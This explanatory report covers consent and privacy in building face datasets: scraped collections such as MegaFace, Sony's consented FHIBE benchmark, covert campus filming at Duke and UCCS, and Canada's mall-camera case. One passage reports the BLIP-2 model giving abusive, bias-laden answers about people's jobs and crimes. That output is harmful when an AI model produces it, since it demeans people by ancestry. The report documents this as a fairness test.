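# Consent and privacy in collecting images of people: photographing them directly or scraping their pictures from the web

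## Who is involved when a picture of a person is collected

Computer systems that find, recognise or generate human faces learn from large collections of pictures of people. The people who build these collections get pictures in two main ways. In direct capture, someone photographs or films people, with or without their agreement. In scraping, a program copies pictures, and often the surrounding text, from websites or search results. Both methods have led to disputes over consent and privacy, some in court, because the people pictured often did not know their pictures were being collected and had no say in it.

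One picture can involve many parties. For example, a couple's wedding photographer takes a picture of a guest, and a friend of the couple posts it on a photo-sharing site. Months later, a company's program copies it into a collection of millions of pictures, and another company downloads the collection to build a product. The parties are the person pictured (the guest), the photographer, the uploader (the friend), the website, the collector (the company that copied the picture) and the later user (the company that downloaded the collection). The guest has probably never heard of the collector or the later user.

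*From Human to Data to Dataset* (Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues, 2023) tells almost the same story about a fictional events photographer whose wedding and birthday pictures end up in several datasets. There are similar real cases. The artist and researcher Adam Harvey has traced many face datasets to their sources. His *Creative Commons Biometrics* describes family and wedding photographs in MegaFace, a face recognition dataset that University of Washington researchers built from pictures on the photo site Flickr. The Canadian filmmaker Brett Gaylor found his honeymoon pictures in MegaFace and in an IBM dataset. *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created "In the Wild"* (Harvey, 2021) lists later users of MegaFace, including Amazon, Google, the Danish National Police, the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and the founder of Clearview AI, a company that sells a search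 engine for faces.

### What each party may hold

The photographer normally owns the copyright and so can control copying of the image. The uploader may be the photographer, or may be someone with no rights to the image. The website's terms of use are a contract that can forbid automated copying.

Collectors often set terms for later users of their datasets, but they rarely report asking the people pictured for consent. Scheuerman and colleagues examined 125 datasets that show people, drawn from public websites, public places, public records or earlier datasets. About half came with a licence or terms of use, and 38.4% forbade commercial use. The makers of only two datasets mentioned asking anyone pictured, or any copyright holder, for consent.

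The guest usually has no copyright and no contract with anyone along the chain, and so has to rely on privacy law. The best-known privacy law is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the United Kingdom keeps its own version. The GDPR governs personal data, which CNPD's *CHAPTER I*, the text published by Luxembourg's data protection authority, defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A recognisable photograph qualifies even without a name attached. The duties fall on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data. The collector and the later user would ordinarily be controllers, and the website and the hired photographer may be too.

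The friend is a harder case because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. A Dutch court had to decide whether that exemption covered a grandmother who had posted pictures of her grandchildren on Facebook and Pinterest and refused their mother's repeated requests to take them down. The judge ordered her to delete them, according to the BBC's *Grandmother ordered to delete Facebook photos under GDPR*. PILA, an Irish public-interest law group, explains in *Dutch court finds grandmother in breach of GDPR* (2020) that the court was not satisfied the posting had stayed personal, because nobody had established what privacy settings she used or whether search engines could find the pictures.

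The ruling depended on where the pictures could spread rather than on who had taken them. Regulators make much the same distinction. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, advises in *Social Media* against posting identifiable pictures of people without their consent, but treats one-to-one sharing in a private chat differently. According to JD Supra's *The GDPR that stole communion…*, Ireland's regulator holds that taking a photograph in public is generally fine, but what someone then does with it may not be.

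### A copyright licence is not the guest's consent

Many photographers on Flickr publish under Creative Commons licences, standard copyright terms that allow reuse in advance. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in research on fair algorithms, reports that people working on face recognition often treat these licences as all the permission they need, including the consent of the people pictured.

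The person who posts a photograph cannot consent for everyone in it. Harvey counts 3,311,471 photographs in MegaFace, taken from 48,383 Flickr accounts and showing 672,057 different people, or roughly fourteen for every account holder. Even if every account holder had knowingly agreed to face recognition research, most of the people in the pictures would have had no say. Most of the photographs were also not licensed for commercial use, yet many of the later users were companies. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) quotes a March 2019 statement in which Ryan Merkley, then the head of Creative Commons, conceded that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy".

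The confusion persists in *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a study of computer-generated face data, which counts a set of 70,000 Flickr images under permissive licences as a significant step towards data acquired with consent. But those licences record only the account holders' permission, and the people photographed may not have given theirs. The makers of Flickr1024, one of the two datasets in Scheuerman and colleagues' sample that mention consent, asked the copyright holders. The makers of another, which used a website of lookalike pictures, asked the site's administrators. Neither group asked the people whose faces they used.

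### From a photograph to a list of numbers

A training dataset is a collection of examples from which an AI model learns. For face recognition, the examples are usually pictures labeled to show which ones are of the same person. The model learns from many such pictures which features stay the same when a person turns, ages or smiles, and which differ between people.

Once trained, the model can measure a face it has never seen. ICO's *Biometric data guidance* (2024), from the UK's data protection regulator, describes the steps. Software starts with a sample, which can come from a live camera or an existing photograph, such as a wedding picture. It extracts features from the sample, often as a string of numbers that looks nothing like a face. When those numbers are stored for reference, they become a face template. To recognise someone, the system measures a new picture, estimates how likely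 it is that the new numbers and the template belong to the same person, and accepts the match if the estimate passes a threshold.

A collector can put the guest's picture in a training dataset, where it helps to adjust a model that may later recognise other people. The collector can also add the guest's own face template to a search database, so that later searches can match it.

The law also treats the measuring as a separate event from taking the picture. Recital 51 of the GDPR, an explanatory passage reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 51 UK GDPR*, states that a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by specific technical means that allow unique identification. The ICO explains that, under the UK rules, the stricter protection for sensitive data begins when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. The guest's legal position can therefore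 change without anyone taking a new picture.

### Whether the person agreed

Informed consent is agreement that a person gives freely, for a stated use, after someone has explained that use and its risks. The person can later withdraw it. Medical research has used this idea for decades. The GDPR defines consent similarly, as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement that the person expresses by a statement or a clear affirmative act. For example, a guest who smiles at a wedding photographer has agreed to a wedding photograph, but hardly to any other use of the picture.

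The timing and scope of consent both matter. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) criticises an exhibition that displayed faces from three older research datasets. The people in them had given informed consent under terms that prohibited redistribution, and the exhibition's makers answered objections partly by saying that visitors who recognised themselves could make a choice then. The paper replies that consent given afterwards is not informed consent. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) adds that agreeing to be in a dataset does not mean agreeing to every later use of it, so the dataset's makers should tell people what it is for.

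Collectors photograph people both with and without their consent, and they also scrape people's pictures from the web both with and without consent. How a collector got a picture therefore doesn't establish whether the person in it agreed.

| | The person agreed | Nobody asked the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Photographed directly** | FERET | UnConstrained College Students |
| **Copied from a website** | FACEBOOK100 | MegaFace |

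The subjects of FERET, a US government dataset from the 1990s, sat for photography sessions and gave informed consent. Sony's recent FHIBE dataset took the same approach. For UnConstrained College Students, researchers at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs pointed a camera with an 800 mm lens out of an office window in 2012 and 2013 and photographed more than 1,700 students and staff. According to Harvey's description of the set-up, these people could not have known. Pictures can also be copied without asking, as they were for MegaFace. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* lists MegaFace among several well-known training datasets and states that no informed consent was sought for any of them.

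FACEBOOK100 is a rare case in which 50 people gave permission for pictures from Facebook to be used. Those people's friends also appear in the set, and Scheuerman and colleagues could not tell whether the friends had agreed. Because a picture of one person so often contains another, even the best example of copying with consent in their sample may include people who did not consent.

### How asking became uncommon

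*About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) surveys 133 face datasets created between 1976 and 2019, which together hold about 145 million images of 17.7 million people. It divides the history of face data collection into four periods, with breaks at 1996, 2007 and 2014.

In 1964, Woodrow Bledsoe, funded by an undisclosed intelligence agency, tried to match a photograph to a book of mugshots by computing distances between facial features. He could process about 40 pictures an hour. In the following decades, researchers who wanted better data had to recruit models, hire photographers and control the lighting.

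FERET (Face Recognition Technology) used the same procedure on a much larger scale. The US Department of Defense and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put $6.5 million into the project, which collected 14,126 images of 1,199 people over 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996. Papers from this time often record the subjects' consent and include a privacy policy. According to the report on a NIST test in 2000, its subjects were unpaid volunteers who had heard what the study was for and agreed to it. Distribution was also slow, since some research groups sent out their data on physical hard drives.

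Some early data came from people who had not volunteered. Government collections also used mugshots and visa photographs, including an archive of Mexican visa applicants. A single NIST test accounts for 14.4 million of the 17.7 million people in the survey.

Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007, was the first face dataset taken from the web. By Harvey's count, it has 13,233 images of 5,749 people, drawn from an earlier collection of captioned Yahoo! News pictures. Researchers valued the ordinary poses and lighting that a studio could not supply, and others soon copied faces from Google Images, YouTube and Flickr. The makers of a follow-up set, LFW+, searched Google for words such as "baby" and "teenager" to find younger faces. Raji and Fried note that datasets of this kind rarely involve even the parents' consent.

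In 2014, Facebook trained a model named DeepFace on four million of its users' images, and it came close to human accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Demand for data then jumped. The average dataset held about 11,000 images in the second period, 46,000 in the third and 2.6 million in the fourth. At that size, asking people for consent was no longer practical. "You just can't keep track of a million faces," Raji told MIT Technology Review in *This is how we lost control of our faces* (2021).

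The survey's most often quoted figures are a fall from over 86% to 8.7%. *Datasets behind face biometrics reveal fields' ethical backslide*, from the trade news site Biometric Update, describes them as the share of datasets with the subjects' consent in the second and fourth periods. The Hustle's *Facial recognition has come a long way* (2021) describes the 8.7% more narrowly, as the share of data sources that were photo shoots with consent.

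The narrower reading is probably right. Raji and Fried charted where the data came from in each period but did not count consent separately, so photo shoots stand in for consent. This misses datasets to which willing, sometimes paid, participants sent their own pictures. The survey is also a little inconsistent about the periods. Its text puts FERET at the start of the second period, but the largest dataset in the table's first period has exactly FERET's numbers, and the table's counts for the four periods add up to 120 datasets, not 133. These problems don't cast doubt on a steep fall, but they mean 8.7% is not a precise measure of how many datasets had consent.

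The survey stops at 2019. Since then, many researchers have turned to computer-generated faces, partly to avoid the consent problem, but this has not fully solved it. *Beyond Real Faces* found that the methods for generating such faces most commonly learn from datasets of real faces. One such dataset is CASIA-WebFace, whose makers took 494,414 images of 10,575 people from the film site IMDb without asking them. DigiFace-1M is an exception, because its makers started from face scans of people who had explicitly agreed.

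## Photographing people who have agreed to it

Few recent image datasets start by asking the people pictured for their consent, and the fullest account of how to do it comes from Sony AI, Sony's research arm. In November 2025 it released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) alongside a paper in *Nature*, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries or areas. Developers use it to check whether software that finds, measures or describes people works equally well for different groups.

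Sony hired data vendors, firms that recruit people for short paid jobs, and the recruits sent in pictures of themselves. Some of the pictures were years old, since Sony accepted anything shot on a device released in 2011 or later. Unlike the FERET researchers, who saw their volunteers in person, Sony had to work out from files and forms alone whether the person who signed was the person in the picture.

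### Recruitment and signature

*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes how Sony collected images of people with their consent. Sony considered ten vendors, tried six and chose four, partly for their ability to collect informed consent. Three of the four supplied the images. Sony barred vendors from rewarding recruits for bringing in others, and from helping anyone sign up beyond ordinary technical support, because it did not want people to feel rushed past the consent form.

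Recruits had to be legally adults in their own country. They also had to answer two of three multiple-choice questions correctly on an English test, because all the project's documents were in English. Sony excluded adults whose illness or disability might leave them unable to protect themselves from abuse, as well as residents of mainland China and of countries under US sanctions.

FHIBE also excluded anyone living in California, Illinois, Texas or Washington. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect face measurements without written consent, so legal caution is a likely explanation, although Sony was collecting signed forms from everyone. Residents of the European Union, which has a strict privacy law, could take part. Xiang and colleagues believe FHIBE is the first public dataset of its kind to include images collected there with consent.

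Sony specified what vendors had to tell recruits before they signed, including the project's purpose, pay and risks. Recruits learned that their pictures and personal details would be public but their names and email addresses would not, and that anyone using the data had to agree not to identify them. They also learned that strangers might misuse the pictures, for example to make deepfakes or pose as them online.

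The consent form covered the publication of face, body and biometric information, its use for the stated purposes, and its transfer to the United States and other countries that may have weaker privacy protection. Each person received a copy. An outside ethics board approved the plan before collection began in April 2023.

This consent is much more explicit than a wedding guest's smile at a photographer. But Hutiri and Hoag play down one risk when they compare it to the risk of posting pictures on social media. FHIBE attaches a person's age, ancestry, nationality, pronouns and skin tone to the picture, and hardly anyone posts all of that with a holiday photograph.

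### Pay

Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the time a task should take. Each vendor first sent Sony a report giving its hourly rate in each country, the number of hours it would pay for and how it arrived at both, according to a companion document, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). Xiang and colleagues checked the vendors' rates against wage figures from the International Labour Organization. The median person pictured earned 12 times the applicable minimum wage.

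That multiple applies to an hourly rate, so a short task could still pay only a modest sum. Sony paid the vendors an average of $10.75 an image, which included whatever the vendors kept. Nobody could submit more than ten images, so a full set cost Sony about $108 on average.

### Identity, age and bystanders

The vendors delivered 28,703 images, and Sony published barely more than a third of them.

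| | Images |
|---|---|
| Delivered by the vendors | 28,703 |
| Removed for poor quality or for not meeting the specifications | 6,868 |
| Removed for problems with consent or copyright forms | 5,855 |
| Removed because someone else may have submitted them | 3,848 |
| Published | 10,318 |

The other 1,800 or so went for smaller reasons. For example, Sony cut pictures at random from groups that had more than it needed.

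The removals in the third row were the hardest to get right. A dishonest recruit can copy a stranger's photographs from the web, sign the form as that stranger and collect the fee. Sony's staff ran each image through a Google tool that looks for copies online and dropped everything from anyone with even one match, which removed 70 people. The tool was wrong in 62% of its matches and could not search pictures behind a login, so reviewers also looked for contradictions, such as a landmark that did not fit the location the recruit had given.

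Afterwards, 2,017 people remained. Staff picked 400 of them at random, searched for each by hand, and removed the 14 (3.5%) they found online. If the rate was the same among the people they did not search for, another 50 or 60 people in FHIBE have pictures on the web that a stranger could have copied. Some of them surely sent in their own pictures, since people post photographs of themselves, but a few may be in a dataset built on consent without knowing it.

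According to Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025), staff decided not to demand identity documents such as driver's licences because that would itself have been intrusive, so age went unchecked. Hutiri and Hoag write that self-reported details such as age have to be taken at face value. The rule excluding children therefore depends on the recruit's word and on whatever a reviewer could notice in the picture.

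People who appeared next to a recruit in a photograph had to sign their own form. Sony used an image generator to paint plausible background over bystanders who had not signed, and over number plates, bank cards and similar details. About a tenth of the images needed this, and staff then checked the results by eye. Sony preferred this method to blurring because a tattoo or birthmark can identify someone whose face is blurred. The changes made no significant difference to how well software performed on the four tasks that the team compared.

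FHIBE protects bystanders much better than FACEBOOK100, where 50 people agreed but their friends may not have. However, this protection applies only to the published version. Hutiri and Hoag note that Sony has kept the raw data privately, and that data presumably includes the bystanders.

### Release and withdrawal

Sony stores names and email addresses separately from the pictures. It removed the exact location and time from each file, and reports disability, pregnancy, height and weight only as totals for the whole group. It will not keep anyone's data for more than 20 years.

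To get the dataset, a user had to give a name, an organisation and a purpose, and accept the terms. The terms forbid identifying anyone, passing the images on, or guessing traits such as a person's race or religion. Users may not train AI systems on the pictures, except to develop ways of detecting or reducing bias, or use the pictures to test tools for policing, emotion recognition or certain sensitive decisions in areas such as education, work and immigration.

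Anyone in the dataset can withdraw from it. Tiffany Georgievski, a lawyer on the project, said the message to contributors was "this isn't forever. You can take your data back." Some engineers were nervous about this, and one admitted to Sony AI's interviewer that they had worried about being left with nothing.

Anyone who wants to leave the dataset can contact Sony, which confirms their identity and deletes their pictures, normally within 30 days. They keep the money they were paid. Sony then publishes a new version of the dataset, replacing the missing images where it can with images of someone of similar age, ancestry and pronouns. It emails everyone who downloaded the old version and instructs them to delete it.

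Withdrawal has limits, which participants accepted in the form. It doesn't undo research that others have already published or software they have already built. Sony does not monitor how people use the files they download, so deletion depends on each downloader's cooperation. This is a weak point, because Xiang and colleagues know of other withdrawn datasets that still circulate in altered forms.

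Sony has tried to reduce the number of stray copies of participants' photographs. Sony AI's *FHIBE Evaluation API*, the instructions for its testing software, explains that the software's reports contain no photographs because it would be hard to find every report showing someone who later withdrew.

In autumn 2026, Sony stopped distributing FHIBE itself. Sony's *Fair Human-centric Image Benchmark Website Terms of Use* (2026), updated on 8 October, ended every earlier licence and required users to delete their copies. The data is now available only from Mozilla Data Collective, a British social enterprise that the Mozilla Foundation set up to give dataset creators control over how their data is used. Participants had agreed to public release, so the move does not necessarily breach their consent, but they now depend on a second organisation that most of them had probably never heard of when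 they signed.

### Cost and size

The images cost nearly $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost about another $450,000. The total comes to roughly $74 per published image, or $380 per person photographed. It excludes the cost of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project, at least part-time, over two to three years.

Much of the expense came from photographing people. Xiang and colleagues mention GeoDE, a set of 61,940 images with no people as subjects, which cost $1.08 an image, a tenth of what Sony paid its vendors. Consent, minimum pay, detailed labels and a search across dozens of countries all add to the price. Rejected pictures do too, because Sony bought almost three images for every one it published.

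The average face dataset of 2014 to 2019 had 2.6 million images. At Sony's price of $10.75 each, that many would cost about $28 million, or nearly three times as much if images were rejected at the rate Sony's were. A large technology company could pay that, but a university laboratory could not. Developers of general image models want collections on the scale of a billion images, which would cost more than $10 billion. Getting consent is therefore a matter of budget for most face datasets, but close to impossible for models that learn from a large share of the web, unless someone finds a much cheaper method.

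Besides money, recruitment and consent limit whom a dataset can include. Some people are hard to recruit, and FHIBE has many more young adults than older people. It has no children, because Sony did not think it could ensure their informed consent. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang said that pictures of children would have made the set more useful and diverse, but that the question of their privacy and rights was too complicated. Developers therefore cannot use FHIBE to test whether a system fails on children.

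People who know what a picture is for also tend to send in pictures where they stand near the middle of the frame and close to the camera. Xiang and colleagues measured variety with a score that rises as the images in a set differ more from one another. FHIBE scored about 70, compared with 29 and 42 for two earlier consented sets and between 86 and 151 for three sets whose makers had not obtained the subjects' consent. On many tasks, software also did better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets, so a developer who tests only on FHIBE may overestimate how well their software works.

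### Being "seen" and being "mis-seen"

Three years earlier, Alice Xiang, who led FHIBE and is Sony's head of AI governance, had explained the reason for building such a dataset. In *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"*, Xiang (2022) argues that police have used face recognition even on people it recognises badly, so being missing from the data doesn't make people harder to find and therefore safer, as many assume. In 2019 police arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, after a faulty face match. He spent ten days in jail and paid almost $5,000 for his defence before the case was dismissed for lack of evidence. Leaving faces out of the data had not stopped police from using the system on people like him, and it had probably made mistakes about them more likely.

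Finding and fixing such errors requires pictures of many kinds of people, labelled with traits such as skin tone and age. Privacy law makes both the pictures and the labels hard to collect without explicit consent. In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to reduce bias, and researchers at first praised it for being much more varied than earlier datasets. Journalists then pointed out that the photos came from Flickr and that the people in them had not agreed to their use for face recognition. Lawsuits followed against companies that had used the data, and the controversy was one reason IBM gave up its face recognition programme.

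The labels can be as intrusive as the pictures. IBM's researchers had no information about race, so they calculated skin colour and measured people's skulls and faces from the photographs. For another dataset, FairFace, researchers paid online workers to guess each person's race, gender and age, and threw out a picture if no two workers agreed. Xiang suspects this removes people who do not fit the categories neatly, such as those who are multiracial or transgender.

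She thinks the conflict is harder to resolve for some uses than for others. Lawmakers can ban police face recognition. But the same family of software helps cars detect pedestrians and cameras focus on faces, and few people would want a car to detect some pedestrians less reliably than others.

The need for diverse faces in fairness testing does not justify scraping them from the web, even though asking people for pictures is slow. To check a system for bias, a developer needs thousands of well-labelled pictures, not millions, and FHIBE shows that a company willing to pay can collect thousands with consent. Scraped pictures are also worse for this purpose in one respect, because the people in them have not stated their age or ancestry and someone has to guess. Xiang told AIhub that she hoped FHIBE would disprove the idea that developers must choose between unethically sourced data and no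 AI.

Developers who did not use scraped images often did not test for bias at all. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) describes some who gave up on testing because they could find no responsibly collected data. A dataset of people who agreed to be photographed removes that reason for not testing.

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing software on eight tasks, including finding faces and deciding whether two pictures show the same person. The results support Xiang's case for looking for bias. Younger adults and people with lighter skin or Asian ancestry were more often in the groups that the software handled best, while older adults and people with darker skin or African ancestry were more often in the groups it handled worst.

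Differences in scores between skin tones varied a great deal from one program to another. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025) reports that one face detector scored 0.63 for people with the darkest skin and 0.72 for people with the second-lightest, while another scored 0.80 for both. A developer therefore has to test the particular program, because a general finding about face detectors would have been wrong about one of these two.

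Some of Xiang and colleagues' findings weaken the case for collecting more faces. Three face-matching programs were less accurate for people who use "she" than for people who use "he", and the team traced the gap to the greater variety of women's hairstyles. They suggest that a developer could make the program less sensitive to hair instead of gathering more pictures of women.

They also tested two general models that connect pictures with text. One of them, BLIP-2, sometimes answered a neutral question about a person's job with "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief". When they asked it what crime someone had committed, it produced abusive answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry than for others.

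However, FHIBE solves only part of Xiang's dilemma. A developer who finds a bias may need varied pictures to train a better model, and FHIBE's terms mostly forbid using its pictures for training. They also forbid testing tools meant for policing, so nobody may use FHIBE to check the kind of system that led to Parks's arrest. That fits Xiang's view that a ban can settle the matter for police, but most places have no such ban.

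### Where consent falls short

Poverty can make a signature weaker evidence of consent. About 72% of FHIBE's images come from lower-middle-income countries, and 45% come from Africa. Twelve times the minimum wage is a strong reason to sign where that wage is very low, and a person who badly needs the money may not weigh the risk of a deepfake very carefully. Paying less would be worse, since people would take the same risk for almost nothing. Sony paid well, explained the risks first and let people withdraw later without returning the fee. The right to withdraw probably helps most, because someone who signed when short of money can change their mind when they are better off.

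High pay also attracted fraud. Vendors offered more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, and the pictures Sony removed as suspicious were more likely to show older people and people with lighter skin. Xiang and colleagues suspect that their own rules on fair pay and diversity made fraud more tempting.

Using contractors adds another risk, because most companies that buy pictures of people never speak to those people and rely on what the vendor reports. Sony vetted its vendors, told them what to say and required signed forms, yet about a fifth of the images they delivered had problems with the consent or copyright paperwork. Sony's staff found these problems by checking. A buyer who accepted the vendors' assurances would have had thousands of such images in its dataset without knowing about the problems.

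Consent forms can also be too vague to show what people agreed to. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 other datasets used to test for bias, and found only four whose makers mention getting consent from the people pictured. They could find no details of how consent was obtained for two of the four, CCv2 and the Chicago Face Database. Dollar Street's makers do explain how they asked, but they did not list AI development as a purpose, and nothing indicates that the people who consented to being photographed also agreed to the processing of their biometric data.

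Even a careful consent form cannot list uses that nobody has thought of yet. Sony told recruits, in broad terms, that others would use their pictures to develop and evaluate AI. Near the end of the project, the team added the tests on general models, which were not in the original plan. Someone who sent in a photograph to make AI fairer may not have imagined a researcher showing it to a model and asking what crime the person had committed. The test served the purpose the person had agreed to, and the results were worth knowing, but it is hard to call the consent specific to that use.

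The researcher Michael Lyons helped to make JAFFE, a laboratory set of photographs of Japanese women posing facial expressions. His *Excavating "Excavating AI"* criticises an exhibition that included JAFFE among other research sets made with consent. The organisers meant the show to criticise how AI developers treat people's faces, but they displayed the women's faces publicly without asking them.

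## Photographing people who have not been asked

Sony recruited people and asked them to send in pictures of themselves. Researchers and companies can instead film passersby, who may never find out. Two American universities built datasets this way in the 2010s. Since then, companies have put face-measuring software into shopping-mall directories and doorbells, and sold glasses that film whatever the wearer looks at.

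### The cameras at Duke University

One day in March 2014, researchers at Duke University ran eight outdoor cameras on campus for 85 minutes each, choosing the periods between lectures, when the paths were busiest. Ristani, Solera and colleagues (2016) presented the resulting dataset, DukeMTMC, in *Performance Measures and a Data Set for Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking*. It contains more than two million frames of video. Five people spent a year marking by hand where each pedestrian went and which figures on different cameras were the same person.

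The purpose was to improve software that follows someone from one camera to the next. Ristani and colleagues give the example of airport security officers tracking a suspect from the lobby to the checkpoint. The US Army Research Office paid for part of the work.

Ristani and colleagues count 2,834 people in the footage. In *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021), Harvey uses 2,000, the figure the researchers usually gave, but notes that their label file lists only 1,812. The cameras filmed some of these people on their way into the university's chapel.

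Duke's institutional review board, the committee that reviews studies of human subjects, had approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and sharing the data only with researchers who asked for it, according to *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) in the student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle. The team instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website.

Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, apologised in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter the newspaper printed. He wrote that he had thought he was following the board's rules. As the board had directed, his team put up posters at every entrance to the filming area with an email address and a phone number for anyone who wanted their data erased, but nobody got in touch.

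The lack of written objections is weak evidence of consent. A student hurrying to a lecture may not have read a poster, and one who did could hardly have guessed who would use the footage. Some people also object without writing to anyone. For Wildtrack, a similar dataset filmed outside the main building of ETH Zurich, the researchers reported posting signs. Harvey found that the published footage includes a student who gives a camera the middle finger and walks away.

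### Where the Duke footage went

Harvey traced the footage by looking for research papers whose authors must have downloaded it. He counted 143 papers from China, nearly half the world total, and 57 from the United States, according to the Duke Chronicle. The users included two Chinese military universities and the Chinese companies Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk, which have supplied face recognition software to Chinese police. They also included Microsoft, IBM and researchers funded by the US Department of Homeland Security.

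These papers are good evidence that the organisations tested software on the students. They don't show that the footage improved any system that police later used, for example against the Uyghur minority in China. Duke's spokesman said the university had no way of knowing what people had done with the footage.

Tomasi wrote that he had never worked on facial recognition and had no interest in who the people were. But anyone could download the footage, so his intentions did not protect the people in it from others who did have that interest. Several groups of researchers used it to make new datasets. One of these, QMUL-SurvFace, is for recognising faces in poor-quality surveillance pictures, and a company that supplies police forces paid for part of it.

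In 2019 a *Financial Times* investigation of face datasets mentioned DukeMTMC. Duke's review board looked into the study after the press reports, and the university closed the website on 25 April. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, gives the later date of 2 June and reports that copies were still freely available the following year.

### A study that followed the rules

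Researchers at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs photographed students from an office window for the dataset UnConstrained College Students, without putting up posters. The Associated Press article *Colorado students photographed for facial recognition study* reports that US intelligence and military agencies funded the project and that it collected more than 16,000 images.

Terry Boult, the professor in charge, told a student reporter that the pictures were taken secretly because people's faces change slightly when they know someone is photographing them, so getting permission would have defeated the purpose (Schmidt, 2019, *UCCS research for facial recognition proved technology not ready*). The article also mentions that University of Maryland researchers working on the same research did get permission. Boult may be right that consent spoils this particular measurement, but that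 doesn't mean the people in the pictures would have agreed to be photographed.

Unlike Tomasi, Boult kept within his approval. His university's review board had classed the work as exempt. In UCCS's *Addressing concerns from the non research community*, his team says this was because the study observed people in a public space, "where there is no expectation of privacy", and did not interact with them. By this reasoning, avoiding contact with the people in a study helps it qualify for lighter review, but researchers cannot ask for consent without contacting them. So the Duke students got an apology and the Colorado students did not, even though there were at least posters at Duke and no notice at Colorado.

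As precautions, the Colorado team held the pictures back for about four years, until most of the students would have graduated, and required users to accept a licence. It also offered to delete the pictures of anyone who objected. But the dataset has no names, so objectors have to send the team another picture of themselves. Even then, the software would miss many blurry shots, and someone would have to check those by eye.

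The team later withdrew the dataset because of a technical flaw, not because of the complaints about consent. Hidden data in the image files made it easier to work out which pictures showed the same person, which made the dataset unsuitable for competitions.

Kasım, Boult and colleagues (2024), in *Watchlist Challenge*, brought the UCCS dataset back, with the hidden data removed and the set enlarged to more than 85,000 faces. They put 1,000 of the people photographed on a mock watchlist and tested whether software could pick them out of the crowd. The competition's web page, the University of Zurich's *UCCS Watchlist Challenge*, invited companies as well as universities to enter. The entrants included a German face recognition company and a team with a member from Brazil's Federal Police.

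Kasım and colleagues consider the pictures stronger because the people in them did not know about the camera, as people under real surveillance don't. They also write that the pictures come from the university's "private premises". That may be loose wording, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that excused the team from asking people's permission.

### The law on photographing people in public

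Boult's view of public spaces matches American law fairly well. The law broadly lets people photograph whatever they can see from a public place, including strangers. The usual justification is that people on a street have already let everyone there see them, so a photographer learns nothing that a passer-by could not. The same freedom protects reporters and people who film the police. Street photography would be nearly impossible if every stranger in a picture had to sign a form.

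Germany, France and Quebec recognise a person's right over their own image. Photographers there may need consent to publish a picture of a recognisable person, even one taken on a public street, with exceptions for uses such as news. Under rules like these, the Duke team would probably have found it harder to defend putting the students' images on a website, where anyone could get them, than filming the students.

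Both approaches developed when people could only look at photographs. A passer-by usually forgets a stranger's face within minutes, but software can turn a photograph of that face into a template and use it to recognise the person a week later or on the other side of the city. This weakens the American argument, because a camera that measures faces can collect something that no passer-by could.

### Cameras in mall directories

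In the summer of 2018, the Canadian property company Cadillac Fairview switched on cameras in the touch-screen directories at 12 of its malls. Software detected the face of anyone in view, turned it into a string of numbers and estimated the person's age and gender. The company wanted to know who visited its malls and when.

The cameras sat behind the glass at the edge of the screen, where few people would notice them. The pilot ended after two months because a visitor to a Calgary mall photographed a directory displaying computer code, including the word "FaceEncoder", and posted the picture on Reddit.

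Canada's federal privacy commissioner and those of Alberta and British Columbia jointly investigated Cadillac Fairview. *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2020) reports that the company argued the system was anonymous and captured nothing, and that its privacy policy supplied any consent it needed.

The commissioners disagreed and treated the numbers as sensitive personal information because someone could use them to identify people. They also found that the company's supplier, Mappedin, had kept about five million sets of these numbers and about 16 hours of test video on a disused server, with no apparent purpose for keeping the numbers. They found no evidence that anyone had used the numbers to identify shoppers.

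The commissioners also did not accept the privacy policy as consent. The relevant passage was in the middle of a 5,000-word document. Stickers at the mall entrances told shoppers to ask for a copy at guest services, but when the investigators did, the request confused the employee. The commissioners concluded that Cadillac Fairview should have asked each person for express agreement.

The company had already stopped using the software, and it deleted the data it did not need for legal purposes. It would not promise to ask for express agreement if it resumed using the software. The commissioners took no further action against the company.

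### Why the shoppers could not sue together

Shoppers then tried to bring a class action in British Columbia. This was probably the only practical way to get a court to rule, because one person's loss from standing in front of a screen is too small to pay for a lawsuit. The proposed class covered everyone who had looked at a directory in one of the malls during the relevant periods, and anyone with them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *BC court won't certify class action*.

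In *Cleaver v. The Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited*, the trial judge refused to let the class action go ahead (Forth, 2025). The province's Court of Appeal upheld her decision on 21 August 2026.

Mach (2026) reports in *Lawsuit alleging Canadian malls collected shoppers' biometric data can't proceed* that the judge found the shoppers had failed three of the five requirements for a class action in British Columbia. They had not shown that the class had at least two members, that members' claims raised common issues, or that a class action was the best way to deal with them.

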